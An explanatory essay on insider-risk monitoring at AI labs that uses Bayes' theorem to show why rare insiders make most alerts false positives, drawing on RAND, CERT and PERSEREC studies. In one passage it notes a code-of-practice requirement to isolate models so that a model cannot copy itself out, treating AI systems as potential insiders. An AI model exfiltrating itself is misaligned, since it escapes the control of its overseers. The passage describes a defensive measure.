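# Insider-risk indicators at AI labs and their false-positive problem

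## What an insider-risk program at an AI lab watches

An insider is an employee or contractor with authorized access to an organization's systems, premises or information. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm through that access, on purpose or through carelessness. Governments and banks have long had programs against insider risk, and AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now have them too. A few of a lab's files would be worth a great deal to a competitor or a foreign state, and the lab's staff cannot work without those files.

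Insider-risk staff look for indicators, which are observable facts about a person or their activity that they think raise the probability of harm. Large downloads and 3 a.m. logins are two examples. But most people who download large files at 3 a.m. are researchers working to a deadline. Few insiders ever steal anything, so most of the people staff flag are innocent. An indicator is useful only to the extent that it is more common among thieves than among everyone else.

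### What an insider can take

Much of the public discussion concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, puts them first because they are the product of all the money spent on training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

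*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND, points out that stolen weights give the thief one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief also has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A method may also fit into a few sentences, whereas weights run to terabytes. Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

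Source code contains working versions of many of these methods. Labs also hold hardware designs and strategic plans, such as which research directions to pursue next. OpenAI has advertised for a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* to protect unreleased products, prototypes and confidential hardware, along with their suppliers and shipping routes.

Employees need much of this for their jobs, so they can reach it without breaking into anything. In 2024 RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gave users full access to the weights. A theft can begin with a command that the same engineer ran the day before for legitimate work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider an insider who passes a method to an outsider to be acting without authorization, even if the login was legitimate. They also warn that the list of people with formal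 access may leave out some who can get restricted material. For example, an internal coding assistant that can read most of a lab's code might give an engineer material that the engineer has no permission to open.

Insiders do harm for different reasons, and the reason affects what a monitoring team can see.

- A malicious insider means to take something, perhaps to sell it or to start a rival company with it.
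- A careless insider means no harm but says too much at a conference, or puts a file where outsiders can read it.
- A coerced insider acts under pressure, for instance from someone who threatens a relative.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about human sources of this sort, and they stressed careless talk, which leaves no trace in computer logs. The study also lists bribery, extortion, seduction and "candidate placement", in which an adversary gets its own agent hired. A placed agent is hard to detect with methods that compare people's behavior with their own past, because the agent has been working for the adversary since joining the company.

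### Three families of indicator

The first family is behavioral analytics, software that learns each user's or group's normal activity from logs and scores departures from it. Security staff often call it user and entity behavior analytics, or UEBA. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a version that builds a baseline for each person, automated account and critical system. It raises an alert at a new route into a restricted project, a jump in the amount of data someone reads, or an odd administrative action. In an ordinary case, a researcher who moves from training models to evaluating them opens dozens of repositories for the first time in the first week, which raises the researcher's score.

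Screening coverage is the share of people with a given level of access who have passed a defined and current background check. Suppose 20 people at a lab may copy the weights, and the lab wants each of them checked every six months. If 19 have a recent check and the other is a contractor whose renewal is queued, coverage is 95 percent. The missing 5 percent is a gap in the lab's paperwork and provides almost no information about the contractor, whereas the other two families concern what particular people did.

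An anomaly flag is an alert that goes off when activity breaks a rule or exceeds a score threshold. The rule can be simple, as in the data-loss-prevention (DLP) software that many companies use to detect files leaving the network. A researcher who uploads conference slides to a personal cloud account may set it off. Another rule could fire when somebody repeatedly copies material from several restricted projects into one place. RAND's 2024 study also described honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to visit, where any access triggers an alert. Many of the experts RAND interviewed thought honeypots were ineffective. The families overlap, since a high score from behavioral analytics also produces an anomaly flag, but it helps to distinguish them because an analyst can read a fixed rule and see why it fired, whereas a score comes from a statistical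 comparison that may take some work to explain.

### What counts as a false positive

An indicator's sensitivity is the share of harmful insiders it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless people it flags, or the share of harmless user-days, where a user-day is one person's activity on one day. The two units can give very different rates. If a system flags every harmless employee on only one working day a year, its false-positive rate is under half a percent by user-days and 100 percent by people.

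Precision is the share of flags that point to a real harmful insider. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a population that is committing the harm in question during a stated period. A key risk indicator is a figure that managers or a board receive regularly as a sign that a risk is rising or falling. Screening coverage or the monthly number of anomaly flags could serve as one. A key risk indicator describes the organization and need not identify anybody.

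A false positive is a flag on someone who is not doing the harm that the indicator is supposed to find. That person may still have breached a policy without meaning any harm. For example, an engineer might break the lab's rules by pasting part of the training code into an outside AI tool to fix a bug. An alert on this would correctly identify a breach, but it would be a false positive if the lab was looking for theft.

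RAND's 2024 study describes a procedure that groups accidental breaches with malicious ones. At the fourth of its five security levels, any interaction with the weights outside a small set of well-understood behaviors raises an alert. Once staff understand what happened, they either add it to the list of legitimate uses or treat it as a breach, "whether malicious or unintentional". This is sensible for protecting the weights, because a leak does the same damage whatever the motive. But the number of breaches is a poor measure of the number of thieves, because it includes engineers whose bugs caused a breach as well as spies.

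The remedy is to specify the harm before counting how many alerts were correct. Suppose a lab's investigators review 200 alerts in a month. They trace 150 to ordinary work, 45 to people who broke a rule without meaning harm, and one to a thief, and they cannot explain the other four. The system's precision is at least 23 percent for rule-breaking but only 0.5 percent for theft, or at most 2.5 percent if all four unexplained alerts were also thefts. Both sets of figures are correct, but if the lab publishes only the first, many readers will think that about 23 percent of alerts involve theft. The lab also needs to report unexplained alerts separately, because failing to explain an alert does not show that the person was innocent.

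Stolen passwords raise a similar problem. RAND observed that measures against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as employees. An alert on a hijacked account is useful to the security team, but the account's owner has done nothing wrong, so the alert is a false positive in a count of harmful insiders.

### What the labs' own teams do

Job notices give a fair picture of the daily work. Anthropic's notice for an *Insider Risk Investigator* describes someone who sorts through alerts from the company's own detection tools, analyzes logs from DLP and behavioral analytics systems, and runs investigations from start to finish with the legal, personnel and IT departments. The investigator also develops and refines insider-risk indicators and interviews employees, and Anthropic asks for three to five years' experience in conducting such interviews. An earlier Anthropic notice put more weight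 on hardware forensics, the examination of physical devices for evidence, and described the team's purpose as protecting intellectual property and trade secrets.

An alert at Anthropic opens an inquiry that a person has to close. The company reasonably wants investigators who can make sound decisions with incomplete information, because a log can show that a file moved but not why.

OpenAI divides the work differently. Its job posting *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes an engineer who would write, measure and tune rules for detecting threats such as access abuse and intellectual property theft, and would supply evidence to colleagues who investigate. In tuning the rules, a lab decides how many harmless people it is willing to flag, since a stricter threshold produces fewer alerts but misses more thieves. The engineer would also balance preventive controls against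 the friction they cause for users. OpenAI's older postings also describe looking for departures from normal behavior. *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* calls for experience with user behavior analytics, and *Insider Risk Investigator* seeks someone to analyze and respond to anomalous activity.

OpenAI lists several sources beyond computer logs that the manufacturing investigator would use: door-access records, visitor logs, device data, procurement and shipping records, and communications metadata showing who contacted whom and when. More sources can clear a suspect faster, as when a badge record shows that an engineer was in the building at the time of a strange login. But with more sources, a harmless person is also more likely to look unusual in at least one of them.

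Neither Anthropic's job posting for an investigator nor OpenAI's for a detection engineer gives the number of alerts or confirmed cases, but job postings would not normally include them. OpenAI expects its engineer to measure the detection rules, so the company presumably has some figures internally. OpenAI also commits to running background checks within the limits of local fair-chance hiring laws.

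### What outside advisers have asked for

RAND's 2024 study is still a useful record of what security specialists wanted at the time. RAND interviewed 32 experts, two of them specialists in insider threats, and sorted protections into five levels by the attackers they should stop. Level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Level 3 is the first meant to stop them. It requires background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the model weights or other sensitive systems. It also calls for automated anomaly detection, manual review of samples of sensitive activity, and telling staff, as a deterrent, that the lab monitors their interactions with the weights.

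RAND also wanted colleagues to report suspicious behavior. It cited a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information out, people had noticed something concerning before the arrest. The figure would be more informative if we also knew how often people notice something concerning about colleagues who steal nothing.

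Some of the strongest measures at level 3 do not require anyone to guess who is dangerous. RAND proposed that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out, at most 50 have direct access on an isolated network, and at most 20 be able to make copies. The output limit slows honest researchers as well as thieves, so a lab can enforce it without accusing anyone. Some experts held that weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

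RAND's Level 4 recommendations add a scheme for people with direct access to weights, modeled on the US Personnel Reliability Program. It would include some employee monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND also suggested occasional integrity tests, but conceded that it was unclear how well they predict misconduct.

The European Commission later set a narrower expectation in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, released on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary aid to complying with the EU's AI Act. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists four of the code's requirements for countering insider threats. Developers should run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model parameters or the systems that manage them.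 They should also train staff to recognize and report insider threats, check training data for tampering, and isolate models in test environments so that a model cannot copy itself out. The last requirement reflects a newer usage in which some authors call AI systems insiders too.

RAND's later work includes much wider surveillance of staff because training methods are harder to protect than weights. A lab can keep weights on a few servers and limit access to them so that unusual activity stands out, but it can't do that with an idea that twenty people know. Level 3 of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' own scale includes behavioral analytics, screening of new hires in relevant roles, and random checks of desks and devices. At level 4, a security team would combine data on building entry, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content and metadata of communications. Staff with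 access to the most sensitive methods would also have to disclose relationships that might expose them to coercion.

These levels rest largely on expert judgment. Twenty specialists contributed to the workshop in May 2025, and they agreed that insiders were a primary risk and that behavioral monitoring deserved investment. They disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the damage to a lab's productivity and culture. The level 4 program would refer "significant deviations from normal patterns" to a security team, but its description sets no threshold for "significant." Each lab would have to choose its own, which would determine how many harmless researchers have their travel and messages reviewed.

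## How rare insiders make most alerts false

Whatever threshold a lab chooses, some harmless researchers will cross it. The number flagged for each real thief flagged depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem combines these three numbers into the precision.

### A yearly test at an invented lab

Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, five of whom steal something in a given year. Once a year the lab runs a test that flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five thieves and about 50 of the 4,995 innocent staff. The test's precision is therefore 4.5 out of 54.5, or about 8 percent, so roughly eleven of every twelve people flagged are innocent.

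To get the general rule, write H for "this person is a harmful insider" and F for "the test flags this person". P(F|H) means the probability of F given H, which is the sensitivity. There are two ways to compute the chance that H and F are both true. One starts from the harmful insiders and gives P(H) × P(F|H). The other starts from the flags and gives P(F) × P(H|F). The two must be equal, so

P(H|F) = P(H) × P(F|H) / P(F).

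Every flag falls on either a harmful or a harmless person, so P(F) is the sum of the two cases:

P(F) = P(H) × P(F|H) + P(not H) × P(F|not H).

For the invented lab, the precision P(H|F) is 0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01), again about 8 percent. Changing only the base rate gives the following results.

| Base rate | Harmful insiders among 5,000 staff | True flags | False flags | Precision |
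|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 45 | 49.5 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 (one every two years) | 0.45 | 50 | 0.9% |

The number of false flags barely changes across the three rows, because nearly everyone is harmless in each. The test is also the same in each row, so asking for a detector's precision makes no sense without saying where someone will use it.

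The theorem is shorter when written in odds. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a thief are 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the two gives odds of 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. A likelihood ratio of 90 is strong evidence, but the initial odds are so low that a flagged employee is still probably not a thief.

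Published figures for detectors can hide this problem. Researchers often test a detector on a sample with a far higher share of wrongdoers than the real population, since a detector learns little from a handful of examples. Twitchell and Fuller (2021), in *Expressing Uncertainty in Security Analytics Research*, recalculated the precision of eight published detectors, meaning the share of their flags that were correct, at more realistic base rates. A detector of crowdfunding fraud was correct in 288 of its 326 flags on its test sample, or 88 percent. At the estimated real fraud rate of 0.7 percent, its precision was 4 percent. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a general formula for this kind of conversion. It holds only if the sample differs from the real population solely in its proportions of guilty and innocent cases.

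A real lab does not know its own base rate, because it can count only the thieves it has caught. If the invented lab had between one and 20 thieves a year, its precision would be between 2 and 27 percent. Twitchell and Fuller found a wider range of plausible precision, from 17 to 92 percent, for an insurance fraud detector whose base rate the company's claim inspectors had guessed.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a test classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. The invented test is 99.0 percent accurate, but a test that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 percent accurate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objected that accuracy gives as much weight to ignoring harmless traffic as to catching an attack. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities, including the share of harmless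 cases that set off an alarm and the share of alarms that are false. For the invented lab, the first is 1 percent and the second is 92 percent, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor is quoting.

Other summary scores can mislead in the same way. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark built from simulated company records, two language models received identical scores for their verdicts on insider cases, although one escalated three employees in total and the other 41.

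### Scoring the same staff every day

Behavioral analytics systems usually score people far more often than once a year. Suppose the lab replaces its yearly test with one that runs every working day and has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per user-day, a tenth of the yearly test's rate per person. If 5,000 people each work 250 days, the test runs 1.25 million times a year and produces about 1,250 false flags, or five every working day.

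An innocent employee has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through any one day without a flag. If the days are independent, the chance of getting through all 250 is 0.999^250, or 78 percent. The other 22 percent of innocent staff, about 1,100 people, receive at least one flag during the year.

Precision now depends on whether the lab counts flags or people. Suppose each of the five thieves spends ten days on the theft and the system flags 90 percent of those days. That gives 45 true flags among 1,295, a precision of 3.5 percent. But the true flags fall on only five people and the false ones on 1,100, so fewer than one in 200 of the people flagged at least once is a thief.

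In practice the days are not independent. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Google that ranks employees by how unusual their recent activity is. The paper reports that a person's rank on one day is strongly correlated with their rank on the next, because each day's score covers the previous seven days. Someone with an unusual job, such as an engineer who fixes problems for many teams, may rank high for months.

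Correlation leaves the expected total at 1,250 false flags but concentrates them on fewer people. If each innocent person who was flagged was flagged on five days, 250 people would be affected instead of 1,100. This is better for most of the staff but worse for those 250. In their evaluation, Kantchelian and colleagues had analysts skip anyone they had audited in the past seven days, and the analysts found more of the simulated attackers for the same amount of work.

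### Axelsson's argument about false alarms

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that a detector is limited more by its ability to avoid false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, where the machines write a million log records a day. There are two intrusions a day, and each affects ten records, so 20 of the million records belong to an intrusion.

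If a detector recognizes every intrusive record but also raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it recognizes only 70 percent of intrusive records, that share falls only slightly, to 58 percent. But if it recognizes every intrusive record and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 1,000, only 2 percent of its alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that a detector in this setting needs a false-alarm rate of less than 1 in 100,000.

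The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows why lowering the false-positive rate can improve precision much more than raising sensitivity. Sensitivity can't exceed 100 percent, so a detector that already catches most thieves gains little by catching the rest, but its false-positive rate can keep falling. In the invented lab's yearly test, raising the sensitivity from 90 to 100 percent lifts the precision from 8 to 9 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.1 percent lifts it to 47 percent.

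One of Axelsson's two reasons to worry about low precision was the number of alarms. Kantchelian and colleagues make the same point about large companies, where 10 million logged events a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. Erbacher describes a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day and a detector that wrongly flags 0.37 percent of the packets, the small units in which data travels. If each analyst could clear 12 alerts an hour, every shift would need almost 37,000 analysts. This is an extreme case because it treats each flagged packet as a separate alert, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller when a detector examines whole sessions.

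Axelsson also worried that security officers might ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He knew of no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. This seems the more serious danger for a lab of 5,000 people. Five false flags a day is manageable, but an analyst who has to dismiss about 28 false flags for each true one may well dismiss the true one too.

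The argument depends on assumptions that Axelsson called subjective. The choice of unit is especially important. Ten records per intrusion may suit a quick attack over a network, but an impostor who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves many more traces, giving the detector more chances. In the invented lab, five thieves who each work for ten days make 50 harmful user-days in 1.25 million, or 4 in 100,000. This is close to Axelsson's figure, so the lab needs a similarly low false-positive rate, about 4 in 100,000 user-days, for half of its flags to be true. If each thief needs only one day, the rate must be ten times lower.

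In the tests available in 2000, anomaly detectors missed Axelsson's target by a factor of ten or more, while some detectors that looked for known attack patterns came close. Axelsson added that nobody had shown the target to be impossible to meet.

### Combining indicators

A lab can combine indicators. If two indicators are independent among thieves, and also independent among harmless staff, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose half of thieves have recently copied files to a personal device, but only 5 percent of harmless staff have, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. For an employee who has done this and also failed the yearly test, the odds of being a thief are 1 to 999, times 90 for the test, times 10 for the copying, or 900 to 999. That is a probability of 47 percent, up from 8 percent with the failed test alone.

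The lab now acts only on people who show both indicators, so it catches just 45 percent of thieves. If it acted on people who showed either one, it would catch 95 percent but also flag almost 300 innocent people, and precision would fall below 2 percent.

Chivers, Nobles and colleagues (2009), in *Accumulating Evidence of Insider Attacks*, built a detector on this principle to catch patient attackers who never do anything blatant. It keeps a running score for each machine or user and multiplies that score by a new ratio whenever a suspicious event occurs, so it can discard the event and still retain the evidence. As a starting point, they suggest that 10 in 10,000 may be corrupt, the same base rate as in the invented lab.

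They tried the method on a simulated network of 200 machines, two of which were attacking the others. Most suspicious events could be traced only to a group of 25 or 50 machines. The running score still picked out both attackers, while a simple count of suspicious events mostly picked out the largest groups, which made the most innocent mistakes. But the simulation generated events at random, so they were independent by design.

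Real indicators are rarely independent. The researcher who downloads large files at 3 a.m. before a deadline may also copy some of them to a laptop for the flight to a conference. These three indicators amount to one fact about the researcher. Suppose the yearly test reacts to large downloads, and people who download a lot also tend to copy files. Then the innocent people it flags are more likely than other innocent people to have copied files to a personal device. Perhaps 60 percent of them have done so, instead of 5 percent, along with 70 percent of the flagged thieves. The second indicator now has a likelihood ratio of 70/60, or about 1.2, and raises the probability from 8 percent to between 9 and 10 percent. An analyst who assumed independence would have calculated 47 percent.

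Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in patients who take several tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that studies of each test on its own are not enough to predict how a combination will perform. That also requires measuring how often the tests go wrong together. For a lab, this means checking how often harmless employees who trip one indicator also trip the next. A lab has plenty of harmless employees to check, but it will struggle to measure the correlation among thieves because it has so few of them.

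According to *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, one positive test is negligible evidence of a rare disease, but enough repetitions give a reliable diagnosis if the results are independent given whether the patient has the disease. Ten flags on one employee in ten days do not meet this condition if each score covers the previous week, because one odd afternoon can produce several of them.

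Multiplied scores may still be useful for deciding whom to look at first. Elkan notes that methods that assume independence tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but usually rank cases correctly. Chivers and colleagues used their scores only to choose which machines to investigate further. Telling a manager that such a score means a 99 percent chance of guilt would be a mistake.

### When a doubtful flag is worth following

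A flag with low precision can still be useful. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a malicious-command detector that produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. They attributed the difference to the base rate, but still thought it better for analysts to sift through false positives than to miss a real attack. Whether they were right depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

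In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) based their method entirely on costs and rejected Axelsson's approach of judging a detector by its false-alarm rate. One of their examples uses a simulated military network in which 43 of 660,000 sessions in a day were attacks. They assumed that missing an attack costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. At its strictest setting, the detector catches 60 percent of attacks, and about two-thirds of its alarms are true. A less strict setting costs the least overall because it catches 72 percent of attacks, even though only about a quarter of its alarms are true.

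The same reasoning gives a rule for a single flag. Let p be the probability that the flagged person is a thief. Let B be the cost of a missed theft, or more exactly the part of that cost which acting now would prevent. Let H be the cost of a false accusation, meaning all the harm that acting does if the person is innocent. On average, acting gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. It pays when the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when

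p > H / (B + H).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same formula, written as 1/(1 + B/H), for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

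A lab can also respond to a flag mildly or harshly. Suppose a theft would cost the invented lab $10 million. A mild response is a quiet log review, in which an analyst spends a day checking what the person did. Suppose the review costs $4,000, including something for the intrusion on the employee's privacy, and would save $2 million on average if the person were a thief, since it sometimes comes in time. The review is then worthwhile if the person's chance of being a thief is above 4,000 / 2,004,000, or about 1 in 500. A person flagged by the yearly test has an 8 percent chance, which is far above this threshold. A person with at least one daily flag has a chance of a little under 1 in 200, which is also above it. An employee with no flag has a chance of at most 1 in 1,000, which is too low to justify a review.

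Suspension would stop more thefts than reading the logs, so suppose that suspending a real thief saves $6 million on average. Suspending an innocent researcher might cost $2 million in lost work, legal claims and colleagues who resign in protest. The threshold is then 2 / (6 + 2), or 25 percent. A flag with 8 percent precision falls well short of that, so it doesn't justify a suspension, though it does justify reading the logs.

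Even a 25 percent threshold may be too low, because three of every four people suspended could be innocent. Many people would find this intolerable whatever the savings, and the only way to include their view in the formula is to raise H. A lab that refuses to suspend anyone unless it is 90 percent sure treats a wrongful suspension as nine times as bad as the loss that a justified one prevents. Much of the harm falls on the employee rather than the lab, so a lab that counts only its own expenses will set its threshold too low.

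A very large B also causes problems. If a theft would cost $1 billion instead of $10 million, and the savings grow in proportion, the threshold for a log review falls to about 1 in 50,000. This is far below the base rate, so the formula recommends reviewing everyone, flagged or not. The threshold for suspension falls to about 0.3 percent, so the formula recommends suspending all of the roughly 54 people flagged by the yearly test. Ulvila and Gaffney found the same effect in their example, where treating every session as an attack costs least once more than about 0.7 percent of sessions are attacks. Someone who says the stakes are enormous can use this formula to justify almost any treatment of staff, unless they also have to show that the treatment would prevent much of the loss.

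The lab can avoid some of these dilemmas by using the log review to decide whom to suspend. Suppose the review clears 95 percent of the innocent people flagged by the yearly test and wrongly clears 10 percent of the thieves. Of the 54 or so people flagged, about four thieves and two or three innocent people remain. The probability of guilt is then 62 percent, well above the 25 percent threshold for suspension. But this works only if the review adds new information, such as a manager's account of what the person was working on. If the analyst just rereads the log that raised the flag and can clear only half of the innocent people, the probability reaches 14 percent, which is too low to justify suspending anyone.

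## Indicators drawn from studies of past insiders

The calculations above used invented figures, such as half of all thieves copying files to a personal device. For real figures, a lab can look at the thousands of past insider cases that researchers have collected. These case files describe in some detail what the guilty did before they were caught, but they contain much less about harmless colleagues, and calculating a likelihood ratio requires data on both groups.

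### CERT's case collection

One widely used collection of insider cases belongs to CERT, a security program at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Work on the collection began in 2001 and grew out of a single study that the US Secret Service sponsored. The institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012) drew on more than 700 cases. The seventh edition, *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), drew on more than 3,000. *Designing and Implementing a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Program* (Trzeciak, 2024) still uses that edition's definition of an insider-risk program.

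The collection includes only public cases in which a court convicted the insider or held them liable. This excludes rumors and mere suspicion, but also every theft that an employer never noticed or settled quietly.

CERT's researchers classify each case by type, such as theft of intellectual property, sabotage, fraud or espionage. They also record the stressors the insider faced, any behavior that had worried people, and how the insider took the data out. The guide lists the five most common entries under each heading. The three lists below are independent, so entries in the same row are unrelated.

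| Stressor | Cases | Concerning behavior | Cases | How data left | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 375 | Went to work for a competitor | 89 | Email | 141 |
| Resignation | 245 | Disgruntled | 57 | Removable media | 90 |
| Change of position | 55 | Suspicious foreign travel | 55 | Paper | 80 |
| Merger or acquisition | 43 | Financial conflict of interest | 53 | Web | 61 |
| Emerging financial problems | 33 | Theft of physical property | 50 | Speech | 42 |

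These counts pool all types of incident, so an administrator who wiped a server after being fired may appear alongside a scientist who stole a formula. They also depend on what public records include. Only 57 of the more than 3,000 cases in the collection list disgruntlement, but the records may omit it because a prosecutor doesn't need to prove that a thief was unhappy at work. Going to work for a competitor is also of little use as a warning if the insider has already left with the files.

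The list of channels is more useful to a lab. Email is first on the list, and software can monitor it. But in 42 cases the insider told somebody the information, and in 80 the insider took the material out on paper.

Some of the coding requires judgment. In one exercise, three CERT researchers rated three disgruntled insiders on a scale from −2 to +2 for how engaged they were in their work, how connected they were to colleagues, and how well supported they felt by their employer. The raters worked from press reports and books and settled their differences by discussion. All three insiders scored badly on support. Gardner and colleagues call the exercise inexact and draw no general conclusion from three cases. The raters also knew what each insider went on to do, which makes it easier to see resentment in their earlier behavior.

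The guide emphasizes departing employees in its discussion of intellectual property theft. It describes a senior research scientist at a chemical company who resigned and, within a month, emailed a document describing a chemical procedure to his account at another organization. Before he left, the company examined his laptop, as it did for all transferring employees, and returned it. Early the next morning, he copied more than 500 documents from it to an external drive. The company confronted him a few days later.

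In their guide, Gardner and colleagues advise employers to review a leaver's activity for at least 30 days before and after the departure, or 90 days if the logs exist, based on CERT's research and feedback from people who run insider-risk programs. Reviewing leavers will not catch every insider. The guide also describes an executive's assistant at a drinks manufacturer who put secret documents and a sample of an unreleased product in her bag, but does not mention any plan to leave. Her accomplice offered the secrets to a competitor, which reported it to the authorities.

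### The critical path

CERT's lists do not explain how an ordinary employee becomes a thief. Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, proposed an explanation with four elements, which they say tend to accumulate in roughly this order:

- Personal predispositions, which include psychiatric conditions, poor social skills, earlier rule-breaking and ties to people with hostile or competing interests.
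- Stressors in the person's private life, work or finances.
- Concerning behavior that others can see, such as arguments with coworkers, security violations or unreported foreign travel.
- A poor response by the organization, which may ignore the problem or make it worse.

One example is Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave an enormous amount of classified material to WikiLeaks in 2010. She had long-standing connections to hackers and a history of family disruption and lost jobs. The Army reprimanded her for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility. Later, after a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified systems.

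The fourth element is the most practical part of the model, because an employer can change its own conduct. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who hacked his former company years after it fired him. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. Gardner and colleagues found some support for this idea in a survey of insider-risk practitioners. Respondents who thought staff felt better supported also reported less computer misuse. The survey had only 23 responses, and respondents were judging their own organizations, but it concerned whole workforces and not only people convicted in court.

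The model's fourth element, a poor organizational response, weakens it as a way of predicting who will steal. In all three historical cases that Shaw and Sellers work through, this response is largely a failure to act or to ask enough questions. Because every successful attack is one that someone failed to stop, an investigator who opens a successful insider's file will always be able to find such a failure.

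The other elements are common among people who never harm anyone. Personality disorders alone affect roughly one American in ten. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 78 percent of insiders had at least one negative event at work, such as a poor review or a conflict, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 percent had one before they handed over secrets. Most employees with ten years' service have probably had such an event too.

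Signs of preparation are probably more informative. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on banks and financial firms in which the insider's planning was noticeable in 37 percent of cases. In 31 percent, someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. Few harmless employees tell a colleague how they intend to take the company's data, so a coworker's report of such plans should have a high likelihood ratio. Its sensitivity is low because in most of those cases nobody else had such information. Shaw later added "crime scripts", the steps insiders take to carry out the act, to the model in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*.

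Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and they offer the model mainly for assessing employees who have already come to the attention of security staff. This restriction is sensible because the base rate of harmful insiders is much higher among people already under investigation for good reason than among all staff, so the same evidence is more likely to indicate a real threat.

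### Convicted spies

The Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department, has published a series of studies of Americans who spied. Shaw and Sellers cite figures from a reference work for clearance adjudicators that PERSEREC distributed. Of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Eleven were heavy drinkers, seven had convictions for drunk driving, and 16 reported a family history of alcoholism.

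Nine of the 24 said they drank more while they were spying. The espionage may have partly caused their drinking, in which case the drinking could not have been a warning sign beforehand.

Another PERSEREC report, *Ten Tales of Betrayal* (2005), covers ten information-technology insiders who attacked their employers' systems. *Identifying at-Risk Employees* (Greitzer, Noonan and colleagues, 2010) quotes its finding that nine of the ten were in a serious employment crisis. Signs of disgruntlement appeared between one and 48 months before the attack. *Ten Tales of Betrayal* concludes that managers could have helped during that time, but that many made matters worse.

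This is a persuasive case for better management but a much weaker one for investigation. Treating an unhappy employee well does little harm if the employee was never going to attack anything. But a warning that may come a month or four years before an attack would keep many unhappy people under suspicion for a long time.

### Turning the figures around

All these studies estimate an indicator's sensitivity, but a lab deciding whom to investigate needs its precision. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of the sabotage in one set of attacks on critical infrastructure, but the share of dismissed employees who commit sabotage could still be below 1 percent.

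Suppose that 500 of the invented lab's 5,000 staff resign each year, including four of the year's five thieves. A researcher who later studied the thieves would correctly report that 80 percent of them resigned. But only four of the 500 people who resigned, or 0.8 percent, were thieves.

About 10 percent of harmless staff resign and 80 percent of thieves do, so resignation has a likelihood ratio of about 8. By Bayes' theorem, it raises the probability of theft from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 125. That is above the 1 in 500 that justified a quiet log review in the earlier example, but far below the 25 percent needed for a suspension. So the invented lab should check the logs of everyone who resigns, as Gardner and colleagues advise, but should not treat anyone as a suspect for resigning. Checking every leaver also means that nobody has to feel singled out.

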